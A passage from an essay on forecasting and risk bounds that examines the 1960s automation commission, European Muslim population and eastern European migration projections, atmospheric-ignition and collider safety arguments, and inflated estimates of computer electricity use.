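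growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − yearly fall in hours.

If output grows more slowly than that, unemployment rises.

The rule is true by definition, so it can't show why output grew slowly, but it can be used to check the claim that machines caused the unemployment of the 1950s. Output grew by 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, and the Commission calculated that another 0.4 points, or 2.8% in all, would have stopped unemployment from rising. The labour force was growing by 1.5% a year and hours were falling slowly, so output per hour must have been rising by less than 2% a year, compared with a postwar trend of 2.8% for the whole economy. Unemployment crept up while productivity was growing slowly, which is hard to explain if machines were the cause. The Commission did not make this point, and its remark that productivity rose unusually fast in the late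 1950s fits badly with its own numbers.

The Commission expected output per hour to grow by 2.8% a year over the coming decade, while hours per worker kept falling by perhaps 0.35% a year. The labour force would grow by 1.9% a year as baby boomers reached working age. To keep unemployment from rising, output therefore had to grow by 2.8 + 1.9 − 0.35, or 4.35% a year. The Commission rounded this to "in excess of 4 percent" and noted that the economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long. At 3.5% growth, unemployment would rise by about 0.85 points a year, from 4% to more than 8% in five years.

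The Commission held that the government could prevent this outcome by cutting taxes or spending more, and it blamed "passive public policy" for the previous decade's high unemployment. Unemployment fell from 5.1% when Congress passed the law creating the Commission to 4.0% when the report was finished. The Ad Hoc Committee's claim that demand could not rise fast enough had proved wrong within two years.

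### Why unemployment fell

The Commission called this fall the best evidence for its view. Killingsworth thought that economists had mistaken a coincidence for proof. Unemployment went on falling, from 5.4% in early 1964 to 3.3% in early 1969, but he estimated that 1.6 of those 2.1 points had nothing to do with tax cuts:

| Cause | Effect on the unemployment rate by 1969 |
|---|---|
| Young men drafted for Vietnam, or staying in college because of the war | −0.9 points |
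| Officials counting people on government work programmes as employed, and the growth of those programmes | −0.5 points |
| Other changes in definitions, 1967 | −0.2 points |

Without them, he argued, the rate would not have dropped below about 4.9%.

Killingsworth's estimates run to 1969, and most of the troops went to Vietnam after the Commission had finished its work, so the estimates account for less of the fall in unemployment that the Commission saw than of the one economists later celebrated. They still weaken the Commission's case, because a successful prediction adds little support to an explanation if something else could have produced the same result. But they don't support the cybernation thesis either. Killingsworth described a mismatch between workers' schooling and the available jobs, and he never said that work was about to disappear.

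### How the Commission limited its answer

Congress had asked about the next ten years, and the Commission said it had not tried to deal with the distant future. It also had reason to think it could see ten years ahead. One of its consultants, Frank Lynn, had studied 20 major innovations and found that the average time between a basic discovery and its first commercial use fell from 37 years before the First World War to 14 years after 1945. The Commission thought a discovery might then need another five years to have a large effect on the economy. Any invention that would matter greatly by 1976 was therefore probably on sale already, or close to it.

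Lynn's figures also show that the pace had quickened, and the Commission accepted this. It rejected the idea that a "glut of productivity" would make paid work obsolete, but in the same paragraph it also rejected "the other extreme view of complacency".

Much of the report concerns people whose hardship does not show in the averages. Farm productivity had risen by 5.7% a year since the war while output rose by only 1.4%, and the number of farm owners and workers had dropped from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. The Commission wrote that many of those who left had "exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto". Coal miners had suffered because they had specialised skills and lived in places with no other employers. The Commission also calculated that if non-white workers kept the same share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national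 rate.

The Commission proposed $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs, permanent help for families who moved away from declining areas, and better unemployment insurance. It also asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance, similar to what the Ad Hoc Committee had wanted. The two groups disagreed far more about the cause and size of the problem than about how to help the people it affected.

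Members who disagreed with parts of the report printed their objections in it. Walter Reuther of the car workers' union and four others thought it lacked urgency. Philip Sporn, an electricity executive, thought it understated the benefits of technology. Thomas Watson of IBM took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers, because his company made them.

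George Terborgh's *The Automation Hysteria* reached a similar conclusion about unemployment with much less care. Terborgh and the Commission differed mainly in what each left out. His publisher was a trade association, the Machinery and Allied Products Institute, but that is at most a reason to check the argument. Bell did check it and found the book a useful compilation of evidence, but he complained that Terborgh concentrated so hard on refuting alarmists that a reader came away with the sense that automation "presents no problem at all".

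### The 1975 projections

At the Commission's request, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment for 1975. It expected 88.7 million people to have jobs, on the stated assumption of 3% unemployment. Official statistics later showed about 86 million at work, on a slightly narrower definition, and 8.5% unemployment. The projections of where people would work were much more accurate. The Bureau expected 3.5 million farm workers and 14.75 million government employees, and the actual numbers were about 3.4 million and 14.7 million.

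The assumption about unemployment proved badly wrong, but the Bureau had labelled it as an assumption, and 1975 was a year of deep recession. Whether technology had anything to do with the failure is a harder question. The Commission had written that if unemployment crept up it would be "the fault of public policy, not the fault of technological change". That sentence is a weak point in a careful report, because it assigns blame in advance and no rate of unemployment could have counted against it. Unusually fast growth in output per hour could have counted against it, but in the United States that growth slowed after 1973.

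Killingsworth, by contrast, thought the misdiagnosis of the 1960s had delayed good employment policy by about ten years. By July 1978 the unemployment rate was 5.7%, almost the same as in 1963, and the government's chief economic adviser was now blaming structural problems.

### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon was wrong about a technology but right about its near-term effects. In a forecast that The American Interest dates to 1956, he said that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". That forecast failed, but he also dismissed the fear of mass unemployment, and he was right about that in the 1960s.

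Simon's argument about jobs depended on how much people would spend. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety*, he expected the average family to earn $28,000 a year, in 1966 dollars, after the turn of the century. The economist Robert Heilbroner, who reviewed his book, thought that people would run out of things to buy long before incomes stopped growing, and that jobs would then become scarce. Simon replied that he had "great respect" for people's ability to find reasonable uses for the money. Incomes grew far more slowly than he expected, but people did not run out of things to buy.

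Simon's correct answer about jobs may have depended on his mistake about machines. If machines had been able to do all human work cheaply by 1976, families could have spent much more without creating many jobs, because firms could have met the extra demand with more machines.

### Beyond ten years

A reviewer of the Commission's report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 illustrated this point with horses. The United States had about 20 million of them in 1910. Their numbers had risen for generations, each ate more oats than before, and they were working shorter hours. The reviewer imagined a National (Horse) Commission in 1907 projecting those trends forward and calculating how much demand must rise to keep every horse employed. After farmers bought tractors, measured output per horse soared because farms produced more with fewer horses, and no amount of government spending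 could have kept the horses employed.

The accounting rule would not have worked for horses because it gives the amount by which output must grow and assumes that producing the extra output will require more of the same workers. That assumption was safe for people in the 1960s, but it becomes less safe as machines become able to do more of what people do, which is why the argument has returned with AI. The reviewer thought the real issue was how the country would divide its income between workers and the owners of machines and land, which the Commission's analysis had left out, but recognized that the minimum income the Commission had suggested could offset any loss to workers.

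Later evidence gives this objection some support. The Wilson Quarterly cites the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for men who had not finished high school. The share of men outside the labour force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18%, partly because more of them retired early. The Ad Hoc Committee had said the unemployment rate would hide this kind of harm. Trade, and competition from women and immigrants entering the workforce, probably explain some of the decline, so the figures don't show how much of it automation caused.

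Workers' share of income fell later. By the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, it averaged about 64% in American businesses outside farming between 1947 and 2000, and was about 58% by 2010. The reviewer was right that the split could move against workers, but it barely moved for more than thirty years.

None of this contradicts what the Commission claimed, since nearly all of it happened after 1975. But it does count against quoting the Commission as proof that automation never hurts workers for long. A stated time horizon is a useful marker because readers know when to stop relying on the answer, though it is less useful if the author chose a short period to avoid an awkward question. Congress had set the Commission's ten-year period, and Lynn's study of how slowly inventions spread was a reason to think ten years was long enough for the fear under discussion, that mass unemployment had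 already begun.

According to The American Interest, the debate stopped almost at once when unemployment fell. Automation began to heavily damage American industry after the recession of 1973 to 1974, when hardly anyone was still discussing it. The Commission's ten years were nearly up by then, so a second inquiry would have been well timed.

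## Stating the assumptions: immigration forecasts in Europe

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment figures for 1975 were a scenario projection, a calculation of what would follow if stated assumptions held, not a prediction that they would hold. Demographers rely on this method because migration depends on wars and laws that nobody can foresee, even though they can count the people already alive and estimate births and deaths fairly well.

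Two European arguments about immigration depended on scenario projections. Demographers used them to deflate the fear that Muslims would soon be a majority, and British ministers used one to dismiss a correct warning about arrivals from eastern Europe.

### The Muslim-majority forecasts

In July 2004 the historian Bernard Lewis told the German newspaper Die Welt that Europe would be Islamic by the end of the century "at the very latest". According to the Washington Examiner's *Islamic Europe?*, the European commissioner Frits Bolkestein caused an uproar when he mentioned the remark in a speech that September. As quoted in RIEAS's *Europe's Sharia Question*, Lewis cited "current trends" but gave no figures for them.

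*Muslim Demographics*, an anonymous YouTube video from 2009, was more specific. It claimed that French women had 1.8 children on average and French Muslim women 8.1, that France would be an Islamic republic by 2048, and that half the Dutch population would be Muslim in 15 years. The video had more than 12 million views by January 2011 (Heneghan, 2011, *Will Pew Muslim Birth-Rate Study Finally Silence the “Eurabia” Claim?*).

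The figure of 8.1 children per Muslim woman seems to have no source. The fact-checking website Snopes could not find one, and quoted the BBC's point that the French government collects no statistics by religion. Algeria and Morocco, which sent France the most Muslim immigrants, had fertility rates of 2.38. Muslims were about 7.5% of France's population in 2010, so if Muslim women had 8.1 children each and other women 1.8, the national average would be about 2.3. According to *French fertility is the highest in Europe. Because of its immigrants?* (2019), the average in 2017 was 1.9, and immigrant women of all religions averaged 2.6.

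### How demographers answered

Muslim women in Europe had more children than other women, but the difference was shrinking. PRB's *Do Muslims Have More Children Than Other Women in Western Europe?* summarises the available figures, which the demographers Charles Westoff and Tomas Frejka collected in 2007. In Austria, the average fell from 3.1 children in 1981 to 2.3 in 2001 among Muslim women and from 1.7 to 1.3 among Catholic women, so the gap narrowed from 1.4 children to 1.0. In West Germany, the gap between Turkish and German women fell from more than two children in 1970 to one in 1996.

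Some groups had started with much higher fertility rates. In Prospect's *Europe's Muslim future* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann reports that the rate among Pakistani and Bangladeshi immigrants in England and Wales fell from 9.3 to 4.9 between 1971 and 1996, and later to less than three. A figure like 8.1 had therefore once been realistic for some recent arrivals, but it would still have misled the video's audience because rates that high did not last.

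Population growth depends on age as well as fertility. Pew Research Center's *Europe's Growing Muslim Population*, published in 2017, put the median age of European Muslims at 30.4 and that of other Europeans at 43.8. A young population has many potential parents and few deaths, so it would grow faster than an older one even if women in both had the same number of children.

Between 2010 and 2016, the number of Muslims in the countries Pew covered rose from 19.5 million to 25.8 million. Net migration contributed the most, adding 3.5 million. Births exceeded deaths by 2.9 million, and about 160,000 more people left Islam than joined it.

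Pew then projected the population to 2050 under three assumptions about migration. All three start from 2016, when Muslims were 4.9% of the 521 million people in the European Union (EU), Norway and Switzerland.

| Scenario | Assumption about migration | Muslims in 2050 | Share in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | All migration stops in 2016 | About 36 million | 7.4% |
| Medium | Ordinary migration continues, but no more refugees come | Nearly 58 million | 11.2% |
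| High | The record refugee flows of 2014 to 2016 also continue | More than 75 million | 14% |

Pew said its projections were "not efforts to predict" and published its other assumptions too. It expected the fertility gap between Muslim and non-Muslim women to narrow from one child to 0.7 by 2050. It assumed that 10% of people raised as Muslims in western Europe would leave the religion, a rate taken from a French survey because no other country there had a large enough sample. It also assumed that nearly a million Muslim asylum seekers would go home after losing their cases. Readers who doubt this last assumption can see how much it matters, since counting all of them would raise Europe's 2016 Muslim population only from 25.8 million to 26.8 million.

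### The growth a majority would need

Pew's figures are enough to test the claim of a Muslim majority by 2050. If Europe's population stays at 521 million, a majority would be more than 260.5 million, about 10.1 times the number of Muslims in 2016. Growing tenfold in 34 years takes about 7% a year. The actual rate from 2010 to 2016, a period that included record refugee flows, was about 4.8% a year. At that rate there would be about 126 million Muslims in 2050, or 24% of that total.

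Holding the total population fixed also favours the alarmists, because it requires the number of non-Muslims to fall from 495 million to 260 million. Pew's scenarios have at least 445 million non-Muslims in 2050, and the Muslim population would have to grow by nearly 9% a year to equal that number.

Lewis's date is harder to rule out. A Muslim majority by 2100 would need the Muslim population to grow by only 2.8% a year over 84 years, which is less than both the 2010 to 2016 rate and the 3.2% average in Pew's high scenario. But the growth rate should fall over time, because net migration of about 580,000 Muslims a year, which added 3% to a population of 19.5 million, would add only 1% to 58 million.

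Kaufmann projected the Muslim share of the population in Austria and Switzerland to 2100. If Muslim fertility falls to the national level by 2030, the share in 2100 would be 21.5% in Austria and 10.5% in Switzerland. If the fall in fertility stops, the shares would be 36% and 23%, and 54% of Austrian children under 14 would be Muslim. Muslims do not become a majority of the population in either country, but two small countries do not represent Europe as a whole, and nobody can forecast migration for 80 years. Lewis's forecast is unsupported and looks unlikely, but its date is still far off.

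### What happened next

The Dutch forecast has already failed. Statistics Netherlands' *Limburg is the only province where most people still identify as religious* (2026) reports that 6% of people aged 15 and over were Muslim in 2025. Including children under 15 would not bring the figure anywhere near half.

Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) has the best count for Europe as a whole. It estimates that 46 million Muslims lived there in 2020, about 6% of the population and less than one percentage point more than in 2010. This 6% isn't comparable with the 2017 report's 4.9% for 2016, because it covers a Europe of 753 million people rather than 521 million. The larger area includes Russia and the Balkans, where many Muslim communities are centuries old. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that Europe was following the high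 scenario almost exactly.

Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Global Muslim Population* (2011) is a better match, since it covers the larger area. It projected growth from 44.1 million Muslims in 2010 to more than 58 million in 2030. Steady growth would have meant about 51 million in 2020, five million more than Pew later counted. But Pew has since revised its 2010 figure. If the population rose 16% to 46 million, as the 2025 report has it, it was only about 40 million in 2010. The 2011 projection implied growth of about 15% in the first decade, so its growth rate was about right but its starting number was too high.

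Their forecast for Sweden was less accurate. In 2011 they expected the Muslim share there to rise five points in 20 years, from 4.9% to 9.9%. It rose four points in ten years, to 8%. They had assumed that Muslim immigration to Europe was levelling off, but Sweden then took in many refugees from the Syrian war. The forecast for Europe as a whole may therefore have matched well partly because errors cancelled out.

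Those who deflated the fear acknowledged this growth. When Pew published the 2011 projections, its associate director for research, Alan Cooperman, called the increases in some countries "substantial" but very far from runaway growth. Even in the 2017 zero-migration scenario, the Muslim share of Europe's population rises by half.

Kaufmann thought other sceptics were too dismissive. Justin Vaïsse of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had exposed the alarmists' poor statistics, but Kaufmann criticised him for then writing, without a projection of his own, that it was "hard to imagine" Muslims reaching even 10% of Europe's population. Pew later published three scenarios, and in two of them the share passed 10% by 2050. Vaïsse may still prove right, but readers could not check how he reached his view.

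All of this concerns how large the change would be and when it would happen. Whether a larger Muslim minority would be harmful at all is a separate question that population figures cannot settle.

### The forecast of 13,000

In May 2004 ten countries joined the EU, eight of them in central and eastern Europe. Britain had decided to let their citizens work there immediately. In June 2003 the economist Christian Dustmann of University College London and four colleagues, at the request of the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, forecast that net migration from these countries (arrivals minus departures) would average between 5,000 and 13,000 people a year up to 2010.

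The statistician Mervyn Stone, who worked at the same university, broke the calculation into its steps in *Prediction of future migration flows to the UK and Germany*. The team had almost no history of migration from eastern Europe to use, because the Iron Curtain had prevented it. They used British survey data from 1975 to 2000 on migrants from nine other groups of countries. Net migration to Britain had averaged about 64 people a year per million in the country of origin. Applied to the new members' population of about 76 million, that rate gave about 4,870 people a year, which the team rounded to 5,000. For the high estimate they added one standard deviation, a measure of how much the nine groups differed, which raised the rate to 164 per million and the total to about 13,000.

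The average was a poor guide to Poland. The team noted that many of Britain's immigrants came from very large countries such as India, Pakistan and the United States, so migrants were a tiny fraction of those countries' populations. Indians and Americans also had no general right to work in Britain, a right that Poles were about to gain. The team tried to include differences in income, but in the British data a larger income advantage went with less immigration. They dropped the variable because this made no sense, so the British forecast did not account for how much poorer the new members were.

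The figure of 13,000 was one standard deviation above an average, and the method did not rule out far higher migration. Yet according to the study's summary, "even in the worst case scenario" migration was "not likely to be overly large".

The forecast also assumed that other large EU countries, above all Germany, would open their labour markets at the same time. The team expected between 20,000 and 210,000 net migrants a year to go to Germany. They warned in the summary that "some" of these migrants might come to Britain if Germany kept its restrictions longer, and in the body of the study they estimated the share at about one in three. They did not add those people to the British total.

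### From caveat to reassurance

Germany kept its restrictions. Of the 15 existing members, only Britain, Ireland and Sweden fully opened their labour markets in 2004.

Beverley Hughes, the Home Office minister responsible, had cited the study in June 2003 as evidence that the number coming to work would be "minimal" (BBC News, *Prof says his '13,000 EU migrants' report 'misinterpreted'*). Some Conservative MPs were already worried that Germany would impose restrictions, and Germany confirmed its plans to the European Commission in November. That month Hughes told Parliament that the numbers "will not be significant" and that Britain could reintroduce controls if the effects were unexpectedly bad (Hansard 2003). In February 2004 she was still relying on the study and stressed that experts had reviewed it (Hansard 2004), but she did not mention Germany in either parliamentary answer.

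The caveat had weakened from one in three in the body of the study to "some" in the summary, and it was missing in Parliament. Expert review could not fix this, because reviewers can approve a calculation without knowing whether its assumptions will come true. Hughes's reassurance was arguably fair in June, but it was complacent by November because she could have checked the assumption against Germany's announced policy.

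One group did check. Migration Watch UK (2003), which campaigns for lower immigration and had Stone on its advisory council, called the forecast "almost worthless" in July and offered its own:

1. Published estimates of migration from the new members to the whole EU ran from 700,000 to 2.6 million over ten years. The group took 1.5 million, or 150,000 a year.
2. About 10% of Poles and 8% of Czechs who wanted to move preferred Britain. With Germany largely closed, the group raised this to 20%, which gave 30,000 a year.
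3. Adding 30% for dependants brought the total to about 40,000.

Migration Watch called this a "back of the envelope calculation", and it guessed when it doubled Britain's share. It also warned that Roma migration could push the total much higher, but two thirds of the workers who later registered in Britain were Poles. Still, although the group had a motive to find a high number, it reasoned better than the ministry did, because it based its calculation on the policy Germany was about to adopt.

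### How wrong the forecast was

The size of the error depends on what one counts. The House of Lords Select Committee on Economic Affairs' *Measuring and Predicting Immigration from Eastern Europe* gives figures for the first full years, while Dustmann and Preston's *How Early Estimates for Migration Flows after EU Enlargement* (2014) gives the average for a longer period.

| Migration from the eight eastern members | People a year | Multiple of 13,000 |
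|---|---|---|
| Net migration, 2004 to 2012 | About 50,000 | 4 |
| Net migration, 2005 to 2006 | 66,000 | 5 |
| All arrivals, 2005 to 2006 | 84,000 | 6 |
| Workers registering for jobs, 2005 to 2006 | 216,000 | 17 |

Only the first two rows measure what Dustmann's team forecast. Politicians who spoke of errors of 1,373% or 2,200% had confused net with gross migration or one year with several, as Dustmann and Preston complain. But the official net figures were probably too low. Dustmann and Preston concede that the census suggests a substantially higher rate, and Brücker, Damelang and Wolf, in *Forecasting potential migration from the New Member States into the EU-15*, put the actual inflow about 160,000 a year above the forecast.

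Dustmann's main defence is that his team's forecast assumed Germany would open its labour market, which it did not do. He told the BBC that if a third of the migrants expected in Germany had gone to Britain instead, the forecast would have been about 46,000 a year using the average German estimate and 83,000 using the highest. He called the result "not very far off". He told the Lords committee he was "absolutely sure" that fewer people would have come to Britain if Germany had opened its labour market.

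He is probably right about that, but Germany cannot be the whole explanation. Brücker and colleagues point out that Sweden also opened its labour market and received only moderate numbers. They suggest that migrants also chose Britain and Ireland for the English language and flexible labour markets, and that cheap flights and a weak German economy helped. Dustmann's model included none of these factors.

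Brücker and colleagues also hold that later events cannot refute forecasts of this kind, because the conditions were different. This is a drawback of conditional projections, since an author whose assumption fails never has to admit any other mistake. A fairer test is the total for the whole EU, which depends less on which countries opened first. Several teams had forecast that about 0.33% of the new eastern members' population would move west each year, and the actual figure was 0.34%. Herbert Brücker had worked on some of those forecasts, so he was partly assessing his own work. But his review also lists one forecast of 1.1%, about three times the actual rate, and it places Dustmann's among those that were too low.

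Stating the assumption about Germany was therefore not enough. Pew's researchers also could not know future migration, so they calculated a separate result for each possibility. Dustmann and Preston say that the Home Office did not commission a forecast for the case in which Germany kept its labour market closed, and that the team did not calculate one. Their later figures imply a range of roughly 12,000 to 83,000 a year for that case. Hughes could hardly have called 83,000 minimal if the summary had listed it beside 13,000.

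The misjudged numbers are not evidence that the migrants harmed Britain. *From EU expansion to Brexit* (Portes, 2025) describes the flows as large, with both economic and political consequences, and people still argue about whether the effects were good or bad on balance. The forecast affected how economists spoke in public. In 2013, when Britain was about to lift its controls on workers from Bulgaria and Romania, the BBC asked Dustmann how many would come. He explained that this time all the other EU countries would open too, and that Romanians tended to prefer Italy, but he refused to give a number.

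## Calculating a limit: atmospheric ignition, colliders and computers' electricity

Dustmann gave no number for Romanian migrants in 2013 because nobody could know it. People who cannot predict a quantity can sometimes still calculate an upper bound, which the harm cannot exceed if the reasoning is sound. They replace every unknown with a value that exaggerates the danger and see whether the harm is still small or impossible. The chemist in the story of the school desks could have done this without measuring the air, by assuming that all the solvent in the glue evaporated into a sealed classroom in one day. If the pupils would still breathe in less than a harmful dose, it wouldn't matter how fast the glue dried or how often teachers opened the windows.

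### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues that an atomic bomb might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse. Fusion releases energy, which could heat the next layer of air and carry the reaction around the world. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, thought this very unlikely. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so nobody could rule it out. The first bomb test went ahead in July 1945, and a year later Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report numbered LA-602.

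The three physicists compared the rate at which very hot air gains energy, as nitrogen nuclei fuse, with the rate at which it loses energy, as electrons give off X-rays. The X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, so a value above one meant the reaction would die out.

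"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) assumed a dangerous value wherever a measurement was missing. Its most pessimistic calculation assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided, that each fusion released as much energy as possible, and that all the energy stayed in the hot air. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature the paper considered. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and at roughly 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to fission more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium with none left over, and the 1945 test bomb had fissioned about one kilogram.

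Later evidence widened the margin of safety. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions, and its physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that even the oceans would burn only if they held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as they do and someone set off a 20-million-megaton bomb.

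In 1946, however, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded a remote chance that the reaction could sustain itself by spreading in a more complicated way than the simple one they had analysed. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

They were right to worry about what they might have left out, because exaggerating every step of a calculation doesn't protect against a missing step. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) recounts that the designers had overlooked a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy. Their figure was a best estimate, but an upper bound that omitted the same reaction could also have been too low.

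A bound also differs from a probability. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no way to derive such odds from LA-602. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

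### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 people began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. They feared that it would make strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a small, negatively charged lump of it, called a strangelet, might attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the Earth.

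Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that a strange-matter disaster would require four conditions, each of them unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last, collisions would have to produce them, and they would have to carry a negative charge. The review also gave an argument that relied much less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused about 10<sup>28</sup> energetic collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface over five billion years. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions in ten years. The Moon has survived, so such collisions are presumably safe.

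The weakness is that a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so whatever the collision makes flies onward at great speed and may break up before it stops. Two beams that meet head on can leave a strangelet almost at rest, where it could start to grow. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. If those collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would move slowly enough to survive and end up in new stars, which would then explode. The three physicists used the number of exploding stars astronomers see to put the risk from ten years of RHIC below one in 50 million. Others found a gap in this argument too, because a strangelet that decayed after a fraction of a second would never reach a star but might last long enough to do harm on Earth.

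Jaffe and colleagues thought these loopholes far-fetched and based their case on theory. Their first version had been less careful about what the Moon's survival proved. According to Kent, it described limits as weak as one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". He pointed out that even the weakest limit in their revised version, one in 100,000, would allow an expected 60,000 deaths, because everyone alive would be at risk. After his criticism they withdrew the reassuring words and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version.

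The true risk may well have been zero, since a limit gives only the highest value the risk could have. But anyone using the limit alone to reassure the public needs one that is tiny compared with the stakes. Kent calculated that the limit would have to be below about one in 10<sup>15</sup> a year to be consistent with the rules for radiation hazards.

### The repaired argument

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, raised a different fear. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes so strong at very short distances that colliding particles could form microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate almost instantly, as Stephen Hawking had calculated, but critics asked what would happen if he was wrong.

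Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, assumed for the sake of argument that microscopic black holes would be stable. Cosmic rays would then have been making stable black holes on Earth for billions of years. Electrical forces would stop the charged ones inside the Earth or the Sun, so the survival of both is evidence that charged black holes are safe. But a neutral black hole interacts with matter only through gravity, and one made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through. Since the LHC might make slower ones that the Earth's gravity could trap, the survival of the Earth and Sun is not evidence that neutral black holes are safe.

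To repair the argument, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral black holes. The rest depended on the distance at which gravity returns to its ordinary strength:

- If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first.
- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old.

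The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies whatever the distance is. To be pessimistic, Giddings and Mangano also had to assume the fastest possible growth inside the Earth, where growth is the danger, and the slowest possible growth inside a white dwarf, where growth would have left evidence.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A physicist who calculates a risk of one in a billion has calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues add the possibility that it isn't:

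total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound still contributes about one in a billion to the total risk, but the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. The same correction would hardly change an estimate of 10%, which some people give for catastrophe from AI.

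One in 1,000 is a modest estimate of how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis which found that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. The calculation by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz took about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

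The risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues showed that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC, and the argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume it was, and wanted more analysis. But a mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues had noted that the assumptions which defeat the cosmic-ray limits do not make dangerous strangelets more likely. For a disaster to happen, several separate pieces of established physics would still have to be wrong. This is a reason to put the risk far below 0.15%, although nobody has a method for saying how far.

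Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Without any mechanism linking the two, they say, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the risks cancel.

If a second, independent argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second part of the sum falls from one in a million to one in a billion. Giddings and Mangano gained some of this protection by arguing first that black holes evaporate, then that stable ones would probably keep their charge, and finally that dense stars have survived. Their gain is smaller than in this calculation because some of the same physics supports more than one of these arguments.

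### How much electricity computers use

No law of physics sets a useful limit on how many computers people will buy. Critics of claims about how much electricity computers use therefore had to count the machines and measure their consumption, and the resulting limit applied only at the time of the count.

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8% of US electricity. They put the share for all computers, including the internet, at 13% and thought it reasonable to project that it would reach half within a decade. Their article, reprinted in Mills and Lovins's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (1999), was headlined "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". George W. Bush quoted the 8% figure in his 2000 presidential campaign.

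Jonathan Koomey's group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate item by item. American Scientist's *The Computer and the Dynamo* (2001) compares the figures:

| Item | Huber and Mills | Koomey's group |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer and accessories | 1,000 watts | 150 to 200 watts |
| Server | 1,500 watts | 300 watts |
| Typical mainframe | 250,000 watts | 10,000 to 20,000 watts |
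| All computers, share of US electricity | 13% | About 3% |

The 3% includes the energy needed to manufacture computers and a share of the telephone network's use. Without those, Koomey's group estimated that all office equipment used about 2%. For the internet alone, the group's *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999) cut Mills's total by a factor of about eight, which reduces 8% to roughly 1%.

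Anyone could have seen that the original claim was doubtful. Huber and Mills counted 100 million machines on the internet, so 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year works out at 2,900 each, or about 330 watts running day and night. Brian Hayes, who wrote the American Scientist article, borrowed a meter and found that his home office averaged 77 watts over ten days, although he writes about computers for a living. The power ratings on his machines' labels added up to 2,400 watts, nearly three times what his whole house used on average, but machines seldom draw anything like their rated power.

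Mills had published his longer report through the Greening Earth Society, which a consortium of coal companies and electric utilities had created. Hayes treated this as a reason to check the evidence carefully, not as a refutation.

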